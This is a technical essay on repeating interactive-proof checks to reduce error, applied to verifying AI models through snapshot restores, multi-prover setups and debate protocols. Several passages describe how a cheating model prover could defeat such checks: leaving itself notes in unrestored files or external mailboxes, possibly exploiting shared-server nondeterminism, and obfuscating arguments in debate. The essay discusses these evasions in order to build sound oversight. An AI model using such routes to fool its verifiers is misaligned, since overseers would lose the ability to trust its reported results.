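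Battagliola, Longo and colleagues found in *A Revision of CROSS Security* (2025) that the forger does better by guessing a one in every copy. This guess is wrong in exactly 22 copies, and the forgery succeeds if all 22 are among the 55 or more copies the forger already won in the first phase. A forgery then takes about 2⁹⁷ operations instead of about 2¹²⁸. The versions with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros lost almost no security, and new parameters can repair the others. CROSS was not among the nine schemes that advanced to the third round of NIST's competition for additional signatures in May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

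### How the loss grows with the number of challenges

Let Q be the number of hash calls a cheater can make and µ the number of challenges in the protocol. Hashing can multiply the soundness error by up to about (Q/µ)^µ, according to *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* by Attema, Fehr and Klooß. If µ copies of a one-challenge protocol are run in sequence and hashed, the increase comes close to this worst case, because the cheater can use Q/µ calls on each copy in turn.

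Attema and colleagues prove a much better limit for a single run of a "special-sound" protocol. They show that hashing multiplies the error by at most Q + 1, however many challenges the run has. In these protocols, anyone who could answer enough different challenges could also compute the secret that the prover claims to know, so a cheater without the secret can prepare for only a few of the possible challenges at each step. In the usual cheating strategy, one lucky challenge at any step is enough to pass the whole run, so the cheater gains nothing from getting lucky at more than one step.

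In a batch of these runs, the cheater needs a lucky challenge in every copy, and it can collect them in stages. For t copies, the attack that Attema and colleagues describe retries the first step until t/µ copies have had a lucky challenge. It keeps those copies, moves to the second step and retries until another t/µ have had one, and so on. With Q hash calls, it succeeds with probability at least

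½ · Q^µ / µ^(µ+t) · κᵗ,

where κ is the soundness error of one copy, as long as the cheater can produce enough different messages at each step and Q is not too large. The live batch does not have this weakness. Its soundness error is κᵗ, and Attema and Fehr, in *Parallel Repetition of (k_1, ..., k_μ)-Special-Sound Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* (2022), proved that the same power limits a prover who is trying to pass without knowing the secret.

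The next table applies the staged attack to a batch of eight copies in which each challenge is lucky with probability 1/65,536.

| Challenges per copy | Live soundness error of the batch | Hash calls for the staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁸ |
| 2 | 2⁻¹²⁰ | about 2⁶⁴ |
| 4 | 2⁻¹¹² | about 2³² |
| 8 | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ | about 178,000 |

The live error stays tiny in every row, but the number of calls the attack needs falls sharply. With eight challenges per copy, the cheater needs only one new lucky copy at each step. This is easier than forging a hashed sequence of eight single-challenge copies, which takes about 524,000 calls, because the cheater can get lucky in any copy it has not yet won.

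Attema and colleagues say the attack applies to some published lattice-based protocols. They note that most papers that hash special-sound protocols ignore the security loss from hashing, even for single runs. If a designer can make the error of one run small enough by using a larger set of challenges, a single run is safer than a batch of weaker ones, because hashing increases its error by only a factor of Q + 1.

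### A failed round must be final

The bound vⁿ for sequential repetition assumes that the provers get one attempt at each copy. If they can attempt each copy up to r times and keep the copies they have already passed, their best chance of passing all n copies is

(1 − (1 − v)ʳ)ⁿ.

For 20 copies with v = 1/2, ten attempts per copy raise the soundness error from one in a million to 98 per cent.

Retries do much less harm if the provers must start again from the first copy after every failure. Ten attempts at the whole sequence succeed with probability at most 10/2²⁰, or about one in 105,000. Sequential repetition therefore reduces the error to vⁿ only if the provers cannot redo a failed round and keep their earlier passes. A live verifier can enforce this by ending the check at the first failure or by confiscating the card. A hash function cannot prevent such retries, because the cheater can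 save its work after each success and return to it after a failure. The verifier can also use saved states to test a prover, but in a hashed protocol the cheater controls them.

The same condition applies outside cryptography. Suppose a company uses an online form to ask a supplier to explain 20 doubtful invoices, and its software accepts an invented explanation half the time. If the form checks each explanation as the supplier enters it and allows another try after a rejection, a dishonest supplier can keep inventing explanations until each one passes, which takes about 40 attempts in all.

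If the form instead checks all 20 explanations together and reports only whether the whole set passed, a supplier who writes a new set each time needs about a million submissions. But if the form lists the rejected explanations, the supplier can rewrite only those, and the whole set passes after about six submissions. Checking the explanations together therefore gives the company little protection unless it withholds the individual results or treats the first rejection as final.

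## Fresh copies and restored snapshots in place of extra rounds

Parallel repetition is weak with two provers because the same two provers see the questions in every copy. Feige and Kilian remark that a verifier can restore the ideal error, vⁿ, by giving each of the n copies to a new pair of provers. The verifier still sends all the questions at once, so the check takes one round. Minzer calls this "essentially identical" to sequential repetition.

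### Why a shared plan does no harm

The 2n provers may meet beforehand, agree on a joint strategy and share a list of random numbers, r.

1. For any fixed r, the answers of pair i depend only on that pair's own questions, xᵢ and yᵢ.
2. Whether pair i wins therefore depends only on xᵢ and yᵢ. By the definition of the value, it wins with probability at most v.
3. The verifier draws the question pairs independently, so for a fixed r the n wins are independent, and all of them happen with probability at most vⁿ.
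4. Averaging over r cannot raise this above vⁿ.

The plan can give every pair a different role, but no pair can react to a question that another pair received. In Feige's game, the cheat that wins both copies half the time works only if prover 2 has y₂ when answering copy 1. With separate pairs, only the second pair has y₂, so the error falls to 1/4. The proof also covers threshold rules. For a fixed r, the wins are independent, each with probability at most v, so the binomial formula for sequential repetition applies unchanged.

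The proof also allows for copies of a single AI model, which may well arrive at the same plan without discussing it. It does require that no information about the questions passes between provers. If all the first provers pool their questions, and all the second provers pool theirs, the result is an ordinary parallel batch with its weaker bounds. If the two members of a pair talk to each other, they can win their copy of the colouring game every time. A small leak does limited damage. In the four-vertex game, eight extra pairs make up for each leaked bit, as eight extra rounds would in a sequence.

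All this is expensive with people or dedicated hardware. The Geneva check would need more than a million separate provers for its 548,500 copies. A company that wanted 159 independent pairs of experts to answer questions about its records would have to find 318 people, have each read the records, and keep them apart. An AI model is much easier to duplicate than a person or a dedicated device.

### Rewindable interactive proofs

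In a hashed protocol, a cheating prover can save its work and go back to it after a failure. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, 2016) analyses such retries as attacks in which the prover rewinds the verifier. When the prover is a model running on the verifier's own machine, the verifier can rewind the prover instead. It saves a snapshot of the model, asks a question, then restores the snapshot and asks another. The restored model keeps no trace of the first question.

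Guan and colleagues define a rewindable interactive proof by treating the prover as a function that takes the claim and any sequence of verifier messages and returns the prover's next reply. The verifier may query this function on any sequence. Querying it on (ρ₁, …, ρⱼ, q) amounts to restoring the snapshot taken after ρ₁, …, ρⱼ and then asking q. The soundness error is the highest probability that any such function, however hard to compute, gets the verifier to accept a false claim.

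An answer given after a restore cannot depend on the other questions, because they are not among the function's inputs. Once the earlier messages are fixed, every possible question has exactly one answer, as if the prover had written all its answers in a table before the verifier chose its questions. If the prover uses random numbers, the snapshot must include them, and they then give a cheating prover no advantage, just as in a two-prover game.

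In the four-vertex colouring game, the verifier can ask one restored copy of the model for the colour of one end of an edge and a second restored copy for the colour of the other end. Both answers must come from a single fixed colouring, so the error of one play of the game is 5/6, the same as for a written colouring and lower than the 11/12 for two provers. The table compares ways of reaching an error of one in a million.

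| Arrangement | Copies | Rounds | Questions | Provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, in sequence | 159 | 159 | 318 | 2 |
| One pair, in a batch (Dinur and Steurer's formula) | 29,206 | 1 | 58,412 | 2 |
| A new pair for each copy | 159 | 1 | 318 | 318 |
| Restored snapshots | 76 | 1 | 152 | 1 model, restored for each question |

The last row lists one round because Guan and colleagues count parallel queries as a single round. The verifier can load the same snapshot many times and ask each copy a different question. A question that depends on an earlier answer still requires another round.

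On a graph this small, the verifier could ask for all four colours. Spot checks are useful when the prover's full answer is too long to read, and they work well only if a false claim causes errors in a large part of that answer. On the graph with 1,000 edges and one unavoidable clash, the verifier would still need about 13,800 copies. Practical protocols therefore have the prover encode its answer so that errors show up almost everywhere.

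### The same power as several provers

Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs and proofs with several separated provers can establish the same claims. To turn a proof with several provers into a rewindable one, the verifier labels each message with the number of the prover it is meant for, and restored copies of one model play all the provers. The soundness error stays the same in this direction because each copy receives only the messages for its own part.

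In the other direction, two provers can stand in for a rewindable one as they do in the colouring game, with the first answering all q queries and the second a random one of them. The second prover's answers define a fixed function, just as a rewindable prover does. Suppose that the first prover departs from this function with probability b. If it does not depart, it gets a false claim accepted with probability at most s, the error of the rewindable proof. If it does, the second prover's question misses the departure with probability at most 1 − 1/q. The total is at most

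min(s, 1 − b) + b(1 − 1/q),

which is largest at b = 1 − s. This gives the bound that the four-vertex game meets exactly, 1 − (1 − s)/q.

The loss is severe when q is large. A check that asks 100 questions at once can have a negligible error with a rewindable prover but an error of up to 99 per cent with two provers. Reducing that error to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, would take 2,759 rounds in sequence or, by Dinur and Steurer's formula, about 4.4 million copies in a batch.

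### Checking a long computation

The main theorem of Guan and colleagues concerns computations that repeatedly consult an oracle, which is an outside source such as a human judge or a database. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The largest such fraction is the robustness parameter, written ε′.

1. The prover runs the computation and fixes an encoded record of every step, including all the oracle's answers. It does not send this record.
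2. By restoring the prover and asking for a few entries, the verifier tests whether the record describes a valid computation that leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε′ of the oracle calls at random, recovers the recorded question and answer for each, and puts the same question to the oracle itself.

Suppose the claimed output is false but the record is otherwise valid. Then, by robustness, more than a fraction ε′ of the recorded answers are wrong. The random sample misses all of them with probability at most 1/6. Errors in the other steps add at most another 1/6, so the total is at most 1/3.

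The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's size. The verifier makes on the order of 1/ε′ oracle queries, regardless of that size. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to 1/ε′ plus the length of the input and output. In the earlier protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier's work also depended on the computation's size or depth. The honest prover's time is proportional to that of the original computation.

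To reduce the error from 1/3 to 2⁻⁴⁰, Guan and colleagues run the check 26 times in sequence, restoring the prover to its initial state before each run. This multiplies the number of rounds by 26, but their proof doesn't require the runs to be sequential. It uses only the fact that each answer depends only on the messages of its own run, which makes the runs independent. That remains true if the verifier starts 26 copies of the snapshot and runs them in parallel. The number of rounds is then the same as for a single run, and the error probabilities of the runs still multiply.

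### What the experiments measured

For their first experiment, Guan and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right for 59.4 per cent of randomly chosen sets of pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many such sets from one image and output whether a majority of the classifier's predictions matched a given digit. The classifier served as the oracle, and the number of calls to it ranged from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

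A single run of the check had a soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, which barely changed as the computation grew because ε′ stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. If 30 per cent of the answers must be wrong, 80 random samples miss them all less than once in two trillion attempts. At the largest size, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than the computation itself and took about an eighth of the time. For computations with fewer than about seven million calls, the verifier would have finished sooner by running the computation itself. The oracle in this test was only a table lookup. With a human judge or a large model instead, the verifier would start to save time at a much smaller size.

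The second experiment compared proving time with that of Flock, a state-of-the-art system that produces short proofs without live interaction. Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography in Flock's underlying protocol with restored snapshots. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest example. It was faster because it did not have to hash its long messages, could leave parts of them uncomputed until the verifier asked for them, and used a lower security level. The lower level was enough because a cheater in a live check cannot retry in private. The guarantee is narrower, though, because a rewindable proof cannot convince someone who has no control over the prover's machine, as a Flock proof can.

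Guan and colleagues present both experiments as a proof of concept. They chose the 50 images in the first experiment partly because the computation was robust for them, so the results do not show how common robustness is. The verifier also hardly needs a prover for a majority vote, since it could estimate the result from about as many random samples as it checked. The protocol is meant for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment included neither. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation alone. Guan and colleagues also assumed that saving and restoring use no resources, although every restore of a real model requires copying its state. Since the provers in the first experiment were ordinary programs that followed the protocol, it measured the resources used and did not test whether a language model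 could get round the restore.

### Storage that the verifier does not restore

The theorem applies only if a restore removes every trace of the other questions. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover has access to external storage that the verifier does not rewind. In the colouring game, a model that can write files could save a note that it has just called vertex A red. After the restore it reads the note, gives the other end of the edge a different colour, and passes. The error of each copy rises from 5/6 to 1, so adding copies does not reduce the overall error.

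For a model that only produces text, restoring an earlier state can be as simple as deleting the later part of the conversation. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not enough for an agent that runs commands on a computer, because the commands change files and installed software. The verifier has to restore files and running programs together, to the same moment, because a program left running can still have in memory what the files contained before the restore.

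Dong and colleagues measured 425 milliseconds to restore a snapshot with E2B, an existing system, and an average of 1.86 milliseconds with their own system, DeltaBox, which records only what has changed since the last snapshot. The 152 restores for the colouring game would therefore take over a minute with E2B and about 0.3 seconds with DeltaBox. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies from one saved state, which suits a verifier that asks its questions in parallel. The restore times cover the agent's working environment and exclude the time the model takes to answer.

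A snapshot of the agent's machine does not capture anything outside that machine. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found that they do not restore external services or reverse the lasting effects of past actions. A cheating agent could therefore leave itself a message in a mailbox or an online database. The verifier can prevent this by cutting off network access during the check and supplying a frozen copy of any data the agent needs.

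Leaks from finished runs are less dangerous. If the verifier completes one run before it draws the questions for the next, the proof for sequential repetition holds whatever the prover remembers from earlier runs. The verifier then only has to isolate the questions within each run from one another. If it conducts the runs in parallel to save rounds, it must also isolate the runs from one another.

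The verifier can also break the isolation by revealing an earlier answer in a later question. For example, "You said that A is red, so what colour is B?" gives the restored model the information that the restore removed. Each question has to make sense without reference to answers that the model should not know.

### Copies that share a server

Copies of a model may influence one another even if none of them can write a file. To save time, servers process requests from many users together and reuse stored intermediate results. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on which other requests are in progress. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by running the same prompts alone and in different groups and comparing the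 scores the model gave to every possible next word or word fragment. With vLLM's default settings and one model, the scores matched exactly in only 177 of 296 comparisons. A mode designed to remove the effect of grouping matched all 296 for that model, but only 193 or 242 for another, depending on the settings.

These differences violate the soundness proof's requirement that an answer be strictly a function of its own history. Qin and colleagues did not test whether a model could use the differences to pass messages between copies, which would probably be difficult. A more immediate problem is that honest models could fail the check. According to *CoRun* (2026), a model can produce different text from the same prompt even with fixed sampling settings and a fixed random seed. An honest model could then give different answers to the same question, and a verifier that rejects at the first inconsistency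 would reject a true claim.

If several copies draw random numbers from one shared sequence, the numbers each copy gets depend on how many the others have already used. *CoRun* avoids this by tying the state of the random-number generator to each request.

Qin and colleagues built an inference program, Vosti, and proved that its scores depend only on the text of the request. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler is correct. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched exactly. The guarantee makes Vosti slower than vLLM with default settings, but other ways of removing the effect of grouping requests can slow output more. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed repeatable output, among 11 on the same server, cut the number of tokens produced per second by 56 per cent. A verifier with few questions could instead run each copy on its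 own machine.

### Reading the shared material once

New copies start with no information about the case, so each has to read the records before it can answer. If a legal check puts 152 questions to 152 new copies, the model reads the same several hundred pages 152 times. If the copies are instead restored from a snapshot taken after the model has read the records, it reads them once, and each copy processes only its own question.

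Such a snapshot does not weaken the check. It contains the records and perhaps a plan for answering questions about them, but no questions. The proof for fresh provers allows any amount of shared planning. Servers already store a model's intermediate results for text it has read, and can reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The danger is that they might reuse results that also reflect another question. Vosti checks that the stored text matches exactly before reusing results, and Qin and colleagues proved that the stored results are identical to those from a fresh reading.

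## Rounds that cannot be batched because each question depends on the last answer

Running copies at the same time, as a batch or from restored snapshots, removes only the rounds that repetition added. A single copy may still need many rounds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI model has written a large change to a program, and another looks for flaws. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library, a claim that a human judge can quickly check. The reviewer could not have raised this point at the start, because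 the library came up only in the coder's trace.

The depth of a check is the number of rounds that such a chain needs. Running n copies of a check with depth k takes nk rounds in sequence and k rounds in parallel. Batching cannot reduce the number below k. Using fewer rounds requires changing the check itself, and most ways of doing so make the messages much longer.

### Random questions that still have to wait

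In code review, the reviewer cannot write the next question before reading the last answer. Other protocols use random numbers as questions, so the verifier could draw them all at the start. The verifier still has to send them one at a time, because the prover must commit to each answer before learning the next question.

In the sum-check protocol, each question depends on the last answer. A prover can use the protocol to show how many assignments of 0 or 1 to n variables satisfy a logical formula. The two sides first turn the formula into a polynomial, so that a variable can also take values other than 0 and 1. They then remove one variable per round.

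Suppose the prover claims that the count is 0, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Let p(x) be the total over the other variables when the first variable equals x, and suppose p(x) = 1 + x. The true count is p(0) + p(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.

1. The verifier asks for p. The prover has to send a straight line g with g(0) + g(1) = 0, to match its claim, so g cannot be p.
2. The verifier draws a random r between 0 and 100. The prover must now show that g(r) is the correct total when the first variable equals r, which is a claim about one variable fewer.

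Two different lines meet at most once, so g(r) is wrong for at least 100 of the 101 possible values of r. In those cases, the prover has another false claim to defend. After the last variable, the verifier evaluates the polynomial directly and checks the remaining claim.

If the prover knows in advance that r will be 10, it can send g(x) = 26 + 49x. This passes the verifier's test, because g(0) + g(1) = 101, which is 0 modulo 101. Also, g(10) = 11, which equals p(10). The prover's claim is now true, so the prover can answer every later question honestly. Sending all the random numbers at once therefore raises the soundness error to 1.

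With 1,024 variables, the protocol takes 1,024 rounds. *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2022) describes a version that packs log n of the n variables into each round, which reduces the number of rounds to about 100. Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. The number of rounds in these proofs still grows with the size of the problem.

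### The price of removing rounds

Babai and Moran (1988) proved that when the verifier's messages are only coin tosses, the number of messages can always be halved, down to a minimum of two. Any such protocol with a fixed number of messages therefore reduces to one in which the verifier sends its coins and the prover replies once. The problems with such two-message proofs form a class called AM. Goldwasser and Sipser extended this result to verifiers that keep their coins secret by proving that such a verifier can switch to public coins by adding two messages. Even the check on two networks, which seems to depend on a hidden coin toss, has a two-message version with public coins.

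To remove a round, the verifier sends its coins earlier than the protocol intended. Take three messages in a row, in which the prover sends x, the verifier tosses coins y and the prover replies with z. Babai and Moran change the order:

1. The verifier sends m independent sets of coins, y₁ to yₘ, before it has seen x.
2. The prover sends a single x and a reply zᵢ to each set of coins.
3. The verifier picks one i at random. The protocol continues from x, yᵢ and zᵢ, and the verifier ignores the rest.

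The prover now sees the coins before it chooses x, but the same x has to work for all m sets. With enough sets, it is very unlikely that any x is unusually good for more than a small share of them. The verifier also sends its pick from step 3 together with its next message, which reduces the number of messages.

For a protocol with t messages and a total length of s bits, the proof uses m = 4st sets of coins. A protocol with 16 messages and 10,000 bits needs 640,000 sets, and the new protocol has nine messages and up to 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Halving the messages again with the same formula could increase the length to more than 10²¹ bits. Each halving roughly squares the length, so reducing t messages to two raises it to a power of about t. This is acceptable in theory if t is a small fixed number. If t grows with the input, the length grows exponentially, as the University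 of Washington's lecture notes *Arthur-Merlin Games* point out.

Researchers have good reasons to think that no method can always reduce the number of rounds to two. If every claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment could be proved in a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly difficult classes of problems that most researchers believe never ends. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved that the collapse would follow, and Babai and Moran derive it in a few lines from their own theorem. PSPACE contains these claims, so the same evidence applies to it.

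A stronger limit holds when the verifier has to consult a black box, an outside source whose workings nobody can inspect. Most theoretical work on AI oversight treats human judgement this way. In *On the Power of Interaction*, Aiello, Goldwasser and Hastad study a game in which the verifier and the prover take turns adding n bits to a string. The verifier's bits are random, and the prover chooses its own. At the end, the verifier asks the outside source whether the string is on a secret list. They prove that for some lists, no protocol can reduce the number of rounds needed to answer the underlying question by more than a constant factor. They also prove that reducing one fixed number of rounds to another sometimes requires longer messages. They built these lists to prove the limits, so the limits may not apply to a particular human judge. But no general method that treats the judge as a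 black box can reduce the number of rounds by more than a constant factor.

Rounds are easier to remove when the verifier's next message is predictable. Leshkowitz proves that if the verifier tosses r coins in total, about r/log r rounds are enough, however many the original protocol had. In a simple version of the method, the prover sends up to r possible continuations of the conversation. Each has a probability above 1/r and may cover several rounds. If one matches the verifier's secret coins, the two sides skip to the end of it. Otherwise, the verifier sends its next message as usual.

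The verifier must check that any two continuations stay identical until the verifier's messages differ. Otherwise the prover could fit an early answer to a question it should not have seen yet. An AI model could similarly answer the most likely follow-up questions in advance. This would help in a code review with a few obvious objections, but hardly at all when the verifier chooses among thousands of equally likely questions.

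### One round with two provers

With two separated provers, the verifier can send all its random questions at once and still hold the provers to the original order. Suppose a single-prover check takes 20 rounds, its questions are random numbers, and its soundness error s is negligible.

1. The verifier sends prover 1 the questions for all 20 rounds and gets back all 20 answers.
2. In the same round, it picks a number j from 1 to 20 and sends prover 2 only the questions that a lone prover would have seen before giving its answer number j. Prover 2 returns that answer.
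3. It accepts if prover 1's answers pass the original check and the two provers agree on answer j.

Prover 2 never sees a later question, so its answers form a legitimate strategy for the original protocol. The soundness error is therefore at most 1 − (1 − s)/20, or about 95 per cent, by the same reasoning as when two provers replace a rewindable one.

The verifier then has to repeat the new check to bring the error down to one in a million. In sequence this takes 270 rounds, compared with the 20 dependent rounds the check was meant to replace. The new check is a projection game, because prover 1's answers leave at most one acceptable answer for prover 2, so Dinur and Steurer's formula applies. Under that formula, which is the best general guarantee, doing the repetitions in one round takes about 84,000 copies of the whole conversation.

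A second prover saves rounds and probably also lets the verifier check a larger class of problems. In 1992 Feige and Lovász proved that two provers and one round are enough for every problem in NEXP, where a true claim may have a written proof so long that checking it takes exponential time. A single prover, even with a polynomial number of rounds, can only handle problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is smaller.

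### A debate that follows one subclaim at a time

In AI debate, one model defends a claim, another challenges it, and a human judges the outcome. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version whose depth is easy to see, with a defender called Alice and a challenger called Bob.

In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees in advance that this is true if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. At each level of the debate:

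1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims, one for each paper in the example, and says which of them are true. Her answers must lead to the claim under the agreed rule.
2. Bob checks how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, and it becomes the claim for the next level.

After d levels, the human judge answers a single question about the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

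Suppose Alice says that 64 of 96 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 48 really do, so she has lied about at least 16 of the 64. Bob picks one of the 64 at random and finds a lie with probability at least 1/4. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the result, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1/50.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each of Alice's answers gets a nonnegative weight, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the answers. In the example with 96 papers, each of the 64 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/16 and the others get zero, so ρ = 4. If the result requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ = q.

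Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change the result, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are false. After d levels, the judge catches the lie with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

Bob picks at random, so he does not need to find the flaw. In earlier debate protocols, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into subproblems so difficult that the honest opponent could not find the false one, even when both knew it existed. Prover-estimator debate reduces this problem by having Bob estimate the probability that each subclaim is true while Alice chooses which estimate to dispute. But it guarantees correct results only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy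 can depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues' protocol improves on this by giving Bob one strategy that works against every Alice and on every question.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single run is guaranteed only a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. Reducing the chance of missing a false claim to at most 1 per cent takes 293 runs, the smallest k for which (63/64)ᵏ ≤ 0.01. In general, a target error of δ takes about ρᵈ · ln(1/δ) runs. Li and colleagues write this as ρᵈ log n because they let the target error shrink as the length n of the question grows.

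These runs can share the same three levels of turns. For a simple rule such as majority, an ordinary program could do Bob's job, so Bob and the judge together act as a verifier and Alice is the only prover. Li and colleagues also treat Bob and the judge as one verifier in part of their analysis. The product rule for single provers then applies, provided Bob draws his picks independently for each run, and 293 parallel runs have an error of at most (63/64)²⁹³ even though Alice sees Bob's picks in every run. If the claim is true and Alice can split it into subclaims with low enough sensitivity, she can win every run whatever Bob does, so running them in parallel does not harm her.

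The table gives the results for ρ = 4 and a miss rate of 1 per cent. Each run ends with one question to the human judge.

| Levels | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs and human judgements | Levels of turns in sequence | Levels of turns in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 72 | 144 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 293 | 879 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1,177 | 4,708 | 4 |
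| 5 | 1/1,024 | 4,714 | 23,570 | 5 |

Batching also saves Alice work. An honest Alice can split the original claim once for all 293 runs, and split a subclaim only once even if several runs pick it. If every claim in the debate has the same form as the one about 96 papers, she makes about 350 splits on average, compared with 879 if she starts again for each run. Requiring her to reuse her splits does not weaken the check, because it only takes options away from her.

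The three levels have to stay in order. If Bob announced before Alice had listed any subclaims that he would pick the seventh, she could make the seventh one true and put her lies elsewhere. Alice could remove the later turns by splitting every subclaim in advance, but if each claim splits into 96 subclaims, she would have to make 9,313 splits and list 884,736 final questions.

Batching also does not reduce the number of human judgements. Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on this number for every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker that errs with probability at most η needs at least (1 − 2η)ρᵈ judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 1 per cent, the limit is 63 judgements. The protocol uses 293, which is within a factor of five of this limit.

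These numbers hold only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge gets 1 per cent of the final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice survives all 293 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. The verifier would then need a threshold for how many losses to allow. An honest Alice would lose 1 per cent of the runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5 per cent, and telling them apart with 99 per cent reliability takes about 1,500 runs. The runs can still share three levels of turns, but the human has to answer five times as many questions.

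### How little the judge has to read

A debate can be very long and still require little work from the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge needs to inspect.

Debaters can argue over the result of a circuit, a computation made of simple logic gates, in two ways. In the turn-by-turn version, they start at the output and walk back towards the input. If one debater claims that an AND gate gives 0, they must point to an input of that gate that is 0. If the other claims that an OR gate gives 1, they must point to an input that is 1. The debaters continue until they reach one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus the input bit.

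In the other version, called cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or accepts her record. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with S gates, this takes log₂ S + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates and 40 levels, the turn-by-turn debate takes 40 turns, and the judge reads 41 bits. In cross-examination, Alice removes the dependence between turns by answering every question that Bob could ask. Each debater then sends one message and the judge reads 23 bits, but Alice has to write a million bits.

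A computation in PSPACE can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to write down. Instead, the defender states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, the challenger says which half is wrong, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After 1,000 rounds a single step remains, which is easy to check. Each of the challenger's choices depends on the midpoint the defender has just stated, so the rounds have to come in order.

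Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even for such problems, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The debaters first hold the full debate, and Alice then writes out the calculation that a judge would make to decide it. Bob points to one disputed step, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters still need every round of the original debate. Debate query complexity is defined with no limit on the length of the transcript, so a debate in which the judge reads few bits can still be long. Letting the judge pick bits at random barely reduces the number it must read, because any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input still requires at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

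The result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the wrong gate, which real models might not do. It also assumes the judge's reasoning is a known calculation that Alice can write out step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge has to draw on human values. A bit in a circuit is easier to check than a sentence in a legal argument, which a person may not understand without reading the pages around it.

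### Fixing the record before the questions arrive

A single prover can also record its whole computation, keep the record private and let the verifier ask about a few entries. The number of rounds then depends on how firmly the prover has committed to the record. Chen and colleagues designed four protocols of this kind for computations that consult an outside source. Three require the computation to tolerate a fraction ε of wrong answers. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the number of rounds for the last two protocols. The soundness error of the proofs is 2^(−σ).

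| Protocol | Sound against | Rounds | Questions to the outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, queries independent of one another | Any prover | Depth of the circuit | σ/ε |
| Robust, queries in dependent levels | Any prover | Depth × number of levels | σ × levels/ε |
| Robust, any queries | Provers with limited computing power | Constant | 1/ε |
| Source follows a low-degree polynomial | Provers with limited computing power | log n | 1 |

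The protocol for dependent queries works backwards from the output. The verifier first checks that the output follows from the recorded answers, and at the end of this check it requests a few entries in the record. But the prover could have recorded the wrong queries, and the correct ones depend on answers from earlier levels, so another check has to show that the requested entries follow from the level before. This repeats until the verifier reaches the original input. The prover also sends short checksums of every level at the start, so that it cannot switch between several nearly correct records. Each check takes more rounds the deeper the circuit is, and it cannot begin until the previous check has determined which entries to verify. Doubling the number of levels therefore roughly doubles the number of rounds.

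The verifier runs the σ copies of each interactive part as a batch, so the soundness parameter σ does not affect the number of rounds. The verifier still cannot batch the protocol's successive rounds, because each question depends on the last answer.

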